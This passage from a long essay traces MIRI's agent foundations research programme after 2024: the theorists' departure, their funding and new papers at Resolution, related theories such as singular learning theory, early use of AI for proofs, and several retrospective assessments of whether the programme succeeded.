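If time were the only obstacle, the pause MIRI was campaigning for would remove it. Suppose the theory needs 30 years of work and advanced AI is an average of five years away. A 5% chance that governments impose a pause long enough to finish any theory would raise the chance of success from 0.25% to about 5.2%. MIRI therefore had more reason to value the theory the more it expected its campaign to work. A commenter on the June newsletter made a similar point, that the value of a pause is the time gained multiplied by the rate of alignment insights during that time.

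MIRI could have answered that theorists can start again once there is a pause. Whether this works depends on how long and how stable the pause is. A commenter on MIRI's January update on the Effective Altruism Forum considered the same question for mind uploading, which means copying a human mind into a computer. If a pause is short or fragile, only a field that already has trained researchers can make full use of it. If it lasts indefinitely, there is time to build the field from nothing. The same holds for agent foundations, and MIRI wanted a very long pause.

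Soares and Yudkowsky had a more radical answer, according to another footnote to the January update. Both believed that humans at their current level of intelligence should not attempt technical alignment at all. They wanted humanity to make people smarter first, for instance by uploading, and leave alignment to those people. So even a pause would not have brought them back to agent foundations. This is the best evidence that short timelines were not their only reason for stopping, since otherwise they would have used the extra time to continue.

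A MIRI employee, apparently Rob Bensinger, gave a similar answer when a reader of the June newsletter asked why MIRI would stop hosting the theorists. He said MIRI still funded some alignment research, expected to fund more, and was open to projects that would pay off only if there was a pause. But its leaders did not have enough hope in "Agent Foundations in particular", though he thought it was good on balance that agent foundations existed. All alignment research faced the same deadline, so the deadline alone can't explain why MIRI dropped agent foundations. MIRI's leaders must also have thought it slower or less promising than the research they kept.

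### Partial results and AI researchers

The model counts only a finished theory as a success. The outlook would be better if each year of work were useful by itself. If AGI arrived after five years on average, theorists with 30 years of work to do would expect to complete about a sixth of it. Thiergart's idea of using theory in safety standards depends on partial results, such as a clear definition that a regulator can adopt without waiting for the rest. But even logical induction, a complete result, gave engineers nothing to use, so a sixth of a theory might be much less than a sixth as useful as the whole.

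AI systems might also finish the work. If they speed up theoretical research tenfold in the last two years before AGI, those years add 20 years' worth of work. A theory that takes 30 years to develop then needs only ten years of unaided work before then. With an average wait of 13 years for AGI, the chance of finishing in time rises from 10% to about 40%.

One reader of the June newsletter drafted an open letter to MIRI along these lines, arguing that the research might be critical and that somebody should keep it ready for a period of AI-assisted work. This plan has two problems. An AI that can do original theory may already be close to the kind of AI the theory is supposed to make safe. And while a computer can check a proof, it takes judgement to decide whether a definition captures what people mean by trusting a successor. That is also a reason to keep people who have spent years on such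 definitions, since somebody will have to judge what the AI produces.

The reader never published the letter. After talking to the team, the reader concluded that the theorists would be better off raising their own money and choosing their own agendas than staying in an organisation "not hopeful about their work". Another commenter thought the split would help both sides, because MIRI could take more controversial positions and the theorists could approach funders who disliked MIRI's politics.

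### The same forecast and a different choice

Some of the theorists who kept working on agent foundations after June 2024 probably had short timelines. MIRI's poll covered most of its researchers, and most of the answers were under ten years. MIRI did not publish individual answers, so outsiders cannot check what these theorists predicted.

Demski gave no forecast when he explained why he would continue. He argued that confusion about basic concepts, such as human values, is what holds AI safety back. A researcher who believes this has little reason to switch to faster work that would leave the confusion unresolved. His main project was still the tiling problem, which for him included the question of when people can justifiably trust an AI. MIRI's leaders mostly agreed with him about the field. In their January update, they wrote that most alignment research either didn't address the central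 difficulties or assumed them away. They disagreed with him about whether anyone could clear up the confusion in time.

Yudkowsky and John Wentworth, another theorist, differ in a similar way. Wentworth studies which concepts different minds are likely to share. MIRI's *July 2024 Newsletter* (2024) includes his guess that Yudkowsky expects AI to think in concepts unlike human ones. If AI does share human concepts, theorists have less left to solve and can get through more of it in the same number of years.

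Short timelines may also have reduced the number of newcomers, though the evidence is only anecdotal. A student who began a five-year doctorate in autumn 2024 would finish about three years before the median date in MIRI's poll. One commenter on the January update thought that MIRI, by giving up on the problem, had demoralised young people who might have worked on it. Another also found this demoralising, but argued that people should do what they think will work and not pretend otherwise to keep others trying.

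Demski reported that several people, some of them inside MIRI, had advised him to continue roughly what he was doing rather than switch. Their advice is consistent with MIRI's decision. Yudkowsky could reach millions of readers with a magazine article and Bourgon could speak to senators, but Demski had spent years on the mathematics of self-trust, and policy work would have made little use of it.

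## 2024–2026: The research after MIRI

From July 2024 the theorists worked on much the same questions as before, but without MIRI's payroll, its confidentiality or its discouraged leaders. If any of these had been holding them back, their work should have improved. This is a rough test, because it involves only a handful of people and AI changed a great deal in the same two years. But it is relevant to two columns of the table of predictions, those on researchers who carried on elsewhere and on other theoretical programmes.

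### From Patreon to a $160 million grant

Donors kept supporting MIRI after it dropped its agent foundations team. At the end of 2025 it raised about $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching funds. That was a little over half its target, but MIRI called the fundraiser the strongest in its history. Previous donors gave 62% of the money.

The theorists had no such base. In the comments on *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, one reader pointed out that Demski would need hundreds of supporters at his highest Patreon level to earn a salary. Another told him to add a $10,000-a-month level, because nobody can choose a level that isn't offered. Demski's *Understanding Trust project update* of January 2026 reports that he found grants and donations during 2025 to cover 2025 and 2026, and that he had started raising money for 2027. He struggled for funds, as the money-and-luck explanation predicts,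 but he did not have to stop working.

In 2026 several of the theorists reunited at Resolution, a non-profit that people from the UK's AI Security Institute and Timaeus, a small research group, started in June under the name Sequent. Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* lists the members as Gillen, Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. At least four of the five had worked at MIRI, and Gillen wrote that the team would continue MIRI's agent foundations research. Resolution wants to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, working on several kinds of theory at once and using AI models to speed up all of them.

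Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a grant of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. MIRI spent about $50 million from 2013 to 2024. Coefficient Giving is Open Philanthropy under a new name, as *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* confirms. So the funder that saw little potential in the agenda in 2016 is now the only funder of the organisation that employs the team. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called the grant "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). The whole process took six weeks, whereas in 2016 Open Philanthropy had twelve people review MIRI's papers before it gave $500,000.

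This does not show that the funder changed its mind about agent foundations. The grant announcement argues for rigorous alignment research in general and never mentions agent foundations. Resolution's launch essay named five research areas and listed agent foundations as one of three items under game theory. The founders hope that ideas from such long-term agendas will have more ordinary uses on top of existing language models. Five people would be 6% to 12% of a staff of 40 to 80.

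More money would not quickly produce a larger team either. Resolution lists a shortage of experienced researchers as one of the bottlenecks to spending what funders offer, and it does not currently plan to hire people who still need much mentoring. Demski's advice to applicants suggests how unusual suitable people are. He mentors for MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers, and the MATS page *Abram Demski* says a student's fit is roughly proportional to "philosophical skill times mathematical skill". Someone brilliant at one and hopeless at the other would therefore usually be a poor fit, although Demski allows that a few such people might manage.

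The new team's attitude to timelines fits poorly with the simplest version of that explanation, in which researchers with longer forecasts carry on and the rest stop. Gillen thinks the work is "unlikely to be very useful" if superintelligence comes soon, and he considers delaying the race towards it a higher priority than technical safety research. MIRI's leaders held much the same views, and they parted with the team. Gillen's group carries on because it sees some value in making gradual progress on the problem and wants to find out whether AI can speed the research up, though he is unsure that it can. He also worried that an organisation devoted to automating alignment research might make AI more capable in general. His best guess is that Resolution will avoid this, but he asked readers not to take the team's joining as an endorsement of everything Resolution does.

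### What the theorists have produced

Demski still works mainly on the old problem of trusting a successor. He wrote *Understanding Trust* with Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport for ILIAD, a conference on theoretical alignment, in 2024. The paper assumes that the agent knows which of its actions would modify it and what each would do. *Communication & Trust*, his paper for the 2025 conference, drops this assumption. Any action might disrupt the agent's computation, and the agent has to estimate how likely that is. This is closer to the situation of a robot that knows it could fall down the stairs and damage its processor. Demski calls the second paper an incremental improvement.

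He uses logical induction to study trust between people and AI. MATS describes a model with two logical inductors, one standing for human scientific and philosophical progress and the other for the progress of AI. The question is when the first should trust the second. The 2016 theorem guarantees that an inductor comes to trust its own later judgements, but trusting a different inductor is harder. Given unlimited time, two inductors that see the same theorems will agree on every statement that somebody eventually proves or refutes. Until then, nothing makes them agree, and if no proof or refutation exists, they can disagree for ever. This matters because people would want an AI's advice mostly on questions that no proof will settle.

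Garrabrant, Eisenstat and four co-authors published a theory called factored space models at the end of 2024. Standard causal diagrams work badly when some variables are fully determined by others, which happens whenever people describe one system at two levels of detail. The new theory starts from a list of independent basic choices that together determine the value of every variable. The history of a variable is the smallest set of these choices that fixes its value, and two variables are *structurally independent* if their histories share no choices.

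Suppose somebody tosses two coins, A and B, and C records whether they match. If both coins are fair, A and C are statistically independent, because knowing how A landed doesn't help predict whether B will match it. But the history of C includes the toss of A, so A and C are not structurally independent. If B is biased towards heads, a match is more likely when A lands heads, so A and C are statistically dependent. The main theorem is that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are statistically independent for every possible weighting of the basic choices.

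Demski puts most of his hope in Eisenstat's *Condensation*, a theory of concepts. Roughly, it is about how to store information in separate pieces so that anyone answering a particular question needs to read only the relevant ones. If all efficient ways of doing this produce similar pieces, that is a reason to expect different minds to share concepts. Demski hopes theorists may soon be able to define agency, alignment and corrigibility in terms that still make sense after a machine's picture of the world changes. This is the 2014 agenda's problem of ontology identification, which was still open in 2016.

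These four papers appeared in about two years, compared with the two papers containing new material that MIRI's researchers published from 2018 to 2020. Demski also wrote a forum post every day in November 2025 and opened his weekly research meetings to anyone. He believes that secret research is significantly slower because it lacks feedback, and says that some people at MIRI disagreed. His experience fits the prediction that the theorists would do better working in the open, but comparing the paper counts slightly overstates what they did after leaving MIRI. He drafted the first trust paper in 2024, possibly before he left, and factored space models build on an idea that Garrabrant had already published at MIRI.

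The output also fits the prediction that researchers facing intractable problems will change the question. None of the four papers offers a general theory of logical counterfactuals. Gillen lists the team's current projects as understanding concepts, trust and legitimacy, and better foundations for game theory. Game theory could lead back to counterfactuals, since players have to consider what would happen if they moved differently, but it is a broader subject.

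The number of people working on agent foundations in 2026 is hard to count exactly because the field has no agreed boundary. A minimum count, excluding students and part-time researchers, is ten: the five people at Resolution, Vanessa Kosoy, Alex Appel, John Wentworth, Richard Ngo, and Alex Altair, who does independent mathematical work on agents. MIRI probably had four to six researchers when it did its best-known work, so the number has not collapsed, but the wider field of AI safety has grown much larger. Ten people equal about 2% of just one group in that field, since a December 2025 survey of technical AI safety included a guess that more than 500 people, mostly at AI companies, were working on adjusting the behaviour of language models after their initial training.

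### Theories that start from neural networks

Singular learning theory, the speciality of Timaeus, began with the Japanese statistician Sumio Watanabe. It describes which solutions a learner will prefer when many different settings of a model fit the data almost equally well, as happens in neural networks. For a learner that follows the rules of probability exactly, the preference for a region of possible settings depends on the quantity

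*F* ≈ *nL* + λ log *n*,

where *n* is the number of training examples, *L* is the average error in that region, and λ, the *learning coefficient*, measures how complicated the region is. The learner prefers regions where *F* is low. In simple statistical models λ is half the number of parameters, but in neural networks it can be far smaller.

Suppose one region has an error of 0.011 and a λ of 10, while another has an error of 0.010 and a λ of 50. With 100,000 examples, the second region gains 100 points for its lower error but loses about 460 for its extra complexity, so the learner chooses the first. With a million examples, the second region gains 1,000 points and loses about 550, so the learner chooses the second. The theory therefore predicts that a learner will sometimes change quite suddenly from a simple solution to a more accurate one, in this case at a little over half a million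 examples. Gradient descent is not an exact probabilistic learner, so researchers have to test whether real networks behave this way. Timaeus does this by estimating λ at different stages of training.

Computational mechanics makes similar predictions about what a network must store. When a data source has three hidden states, the best a predictor can do is track how likely each one is. These three probabilities correspond to a point in a triangle, and for some sources, the points the predictor can reach form a fractal. In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on data from such a source and found the same fractal in its internal activity, although the training data didn't label the hidden states.

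Both programmes have grown. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists a grant of $1.56 million to Timaeus, whose founders now help to run an organisation with a hundred times as much money. Resolution also described Simplex, a group that works on computational mechanics, as scaling up. The deep learning explanation predicts this growth for theories linked to neural networks. It accounts less well for Resolution's later decision to hire a team whose listed projects don't concern neural networks.

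Support has grown more than practical success. Resolution acknowledged that no non-profit working on alignment theory had yet affected how deep learning works at the scale of the leading AI models. The admission is more believable because Resolution's founders have an interest in describing their field favourably. Resolution expects singular learning theory to show researchers when to intervene in training, but not what behaviour to aim for.

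This growth counts against the prediction that short timelines would make all slow programmes lose support together. Resolution's founders think superintelligence might arrive within a few years, yet they raised more money for alignment theory than MIRI ever did. They still pursue theory because they are betting that AI can speed it up.

Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda did not shrink, even though it is not about neural networks. Kosoy studies idealised learners and tries to prove limits on their *regret*, which is how much worse a learner does than it would have done with the best available strategy. She and Appel were still publishing theorems in 2025, on learners whose hypotheses describe the world only partly. The agenda's survival shows that a theory can go on without a link to deep learning. But it does little to explain why larger programmes shrink, because two or three determined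 people can keep an agenda of this size going under almost any conditions.

The role of donors is also hard to separate from the other explanations. Open Philanthropy provided much of MIRI's funding, then funded Timaeus and, after renaming itself Coefficient Giving, Resolution. The grants would look the same whether theories of neural networks grew because they were more useful or because one funder found them easier to believe in.

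### AI that writes proofs

Resolution was founded partly because AI models had begun to do original mathematics. Its founders cite Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which an AI model helped disprove. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

Nobody seems to have published an attempt to use a 2026 model on logical counterfactuals or the other central open problems of the 2014 agenda. This is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because people seldom write up failures. But researchers use AI for smaller jobs. In *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a discussion from early 2026, one researcher wrote that Claude Code could run simple tests well but had mediocre taste, and was otherwise "mostly Google Search Plus Plus". By October 2026, AI was helping more substantially. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game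 Theory* (2026) studies people who fail to cooperate with their own future selves, as if each self were a separate player. Its author, whom Ngo mentored, discloses that the mathematics relied heavily on AI.

Most of the open problems are poorly suited to a machine that proves theorems, because they don't have a theorem to prove. Erdős left a precise claim to prove or disprove, but for logical counterfactuals, somebody first has to define what it means for one mathematical fact to depend on another. Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and warns that mistakes in work that depends on taste can be very hard to catch.

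An AI model could still help with definitions. A theorist could propose a rule for counterfactuals and ask the model to prove what the rule recommends in the five-and-ten problem and at the troll bridge. Most bad rules would fail within minutes. But the theorist would still have to think of the rules. If proving things took half of a theorist's time and AI did it instantly, the research would go only twice as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI would also have to do most of the search for good definitions.

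### Five retrospective verdicts

Several people connected with the programme have assessed it since 2024. Jessica Taylor gave her assessment after the team closed, and Wentworth published a postmortem of the whole alignment field in December 2024. A MIRI employee gave a personal opinion while answering donors' questions during MIRI's 2025 fundraiser. Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025) defended the method. Ngo wrote a retrospective in 2026 and followed it with *What just happened?*

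| Author | Verdict | Main evidence | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | MIRI's project failed | The theory is far from complete and the team is gone | Worked on the agenda, left in 2017 and expected failure from about then |
| MIRI employee | The team was a clear success for its time | Its research, and the spread of its ideas about agency | Was answering potential donors |
| Wentworth | Researchers drifted to easier problems | What people in the field chose to work on | Runs a theoretical programme of his own |
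| Altair | The method is sound but needs more people and time | Precedents such as the theory of computation | More than three years of work, with no finished theory yet |
| Ngo | The field turned away for bad reasons | The history of the AI companies and of the main funder | Formerly at DeepMind and OpenAI, now works on agent foundations |

Taylor and the MIRI employee differ mostly about what the programme was for. Taylor judges it by Yudkowsky's ambition to turn philosophy, within decades, into ideas precise enough to program with. By that standard she calls it "unambiguously a failed project", despite some progress such as logical induction. She leaves open whether the starting ideas were wrong, or whether they were mostly right and hiring strong mathematicians was the wrong way to complete them. She thought better ideas about agency might come from people trying to understand deep learning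 systems.

The employee measures success by papers and influence. On the same occasion, the employee called a large research push of 2020 and 2021 "absolutely the right bet", though it produced essentially nothing. A bad outcome can't refute a claim that the odds were good, so that remark is little help in judging MIRI's decisions. The claim about agent foundations is easier to check, and the work since 2024 supports it, because researchers outside MIRI still build on logical induction and embedded agency. But ideas can be central to how people discuss agency without making any AI safer, and Taylor would not count such ideas as success.

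Wentworth compared the field to the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that is where he can see. He argued that newcomers to alignment get stuck on the hard part and move to something on which they can make visible progress. This is plausible and matches what happened to recruitment after 2016. But people would also leave a problem that could not be solved, so their leaving doesn't show whether they were wrong to go. Altair's most detailed critic pointed out that Wentworth's own attempt to get quickly from theory to a practical product failed.

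Altair concedes that his work looks odd from outside. He studies a real phenomenon, as scientists do, but he uses proofs and has never felt that he needed to run an experiment next. The powerful agents he cares about do not exist yet, and he would not want anyone to build one to learn from it. He thinks researchers already have the information they need about agents and only need to understand it. His model is the theory of computation, much of which Alan Turing worked out before anyone had a general-purpose electronic computer.

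Altair's critics think he is relying on a lucky case. In their view, people remember the mathematical definition of computation for its beauty because most attempts to formalise an intuitive idea turn out worse. One critic, in a detailed reply, also argued that Altair could experiment on humans, who are intelligent and sometimes behave like agents, and on current AI models, which are easy to test. If a theory of agency applies to neither, the critic saw little reason to trust it about the first dangerous AI. The critic wanted a theory that could establish how far humans and current models are agents, and doubted that anyone could settle this without new data.

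Altair replied that the critic had taken him too literally. He said he constantly checks his assumptions against reality and will look for concrete applications once he has a theory that makes strong claims. He would not be surprised if that took a few more years. Another defender argued that rare theoretical successes that began with thought experiments, such as Galileo's relativity and Einstein's account of simultaneity, were valuable enough to make up for many failures. The critic answered that all of these ideas had to survive experiments before anyone relied on them.

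One researcher in the discussion had expected language models to predict data from random programs reasonably well without special training, and he reported that they apparently do. This answers the charge that no such theory makes testable predictions about current systems, but the prediction comes from Solomonoff's 1964 theory, and the critics were asking about theories of agents. Altair's patience is reasonable for a mathematician but harder to justify on short timelines. Funders also can't distinguish slow progress from none when a theory doesn't yet make testable predictions.

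Ngo blames the field's institutions. He thinks the field suffered from having one dominant funder whose agenda conflicted with that of its founders, and from pressure to put its ideas in terms that machine learning researchers would accept. In *What just happened?* he adds that the word "alignment" came to cover almost anything. For example, John Schulman of OpenAI worked on WebGPT, a system that let a language model browse the internet. He argued that this was alignment work, roughly because a model would be more honest if it could look things up. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project, which became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. This broad use of the word let people leave the original problems without feeling that they had left alignment.

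Yudkowsky offers some support for the claim about funding. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he recalls Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that Cotra's long timelines and Carlsmith's low estimate of the risk represented the views that would determine MIRI's chances of a grant. This doesn't fit well with the grants themselves, since Open Philanthropy made its largest award to MIRI in 2020, the year of Cotra's forecast. Ngo's account fits the rest of the field better, where the funder created jobs and MIRI had little say.

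Some of the objections to Ngo came from people who sympathised with him. One reader suggested that alignment researchers did more to make AI powerful than to make it safe simply because power was much easier to achieve. If so, the field may have had no better route available, and its leaders may not have made the mistakes Ngo describes. Wei Dai thought Ngo was too easy on MIRI, whose strategy Dai considered just as bad as the funder's. Others asked whether a real science of intelligence would also help people build stronger AI. Expected utility theory, for instance, arguably helped researchers make sense of reward, and so may have sped up reinforcement learning. Ngo believes that agent foundations helps alignment more than capabilities, but he admitted that his argument for this still had a deep gap.

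Ngo counts building automated alignment researchers among the field's current mistakes, because it closely resembles work on making AI more capable. Automating alignment research is Resolution's central plan, so the criticism applies directly to the new team. Its scientific leader, Geoffrey Irving, also supported scaling up language models at OpenAI, according to *What just happened?*.

The bluntest dissent came from an early contributor whom the paper on provably cooperating programs credits with its main result. He does not think agent foundations has much to do with aligning the AI that companies are now building. He called it "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy, and said he was allergic to overselling it. He has less to gain from this judgement than most of the other authors have from theirs.

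Another reader told Ngo that technical safety research had recently gone better than he acknowledged, and named computational mechanics, singular learning theory, multi-agent game theory, and work that uses causal diagrams to define an agent. Ngo liked all four, but replied that none of them was prosaic alignment or needed hands-on work with language models, and that he would count at least the last two as agent foundations. By that definition, the field is larger and healthier than a count of MIRI's former staff suggests. But the field also becomes harder to test, because if successful theories of agents count as agent foundations wherever they come from, their success is little evidence about the programme that MIRI began.
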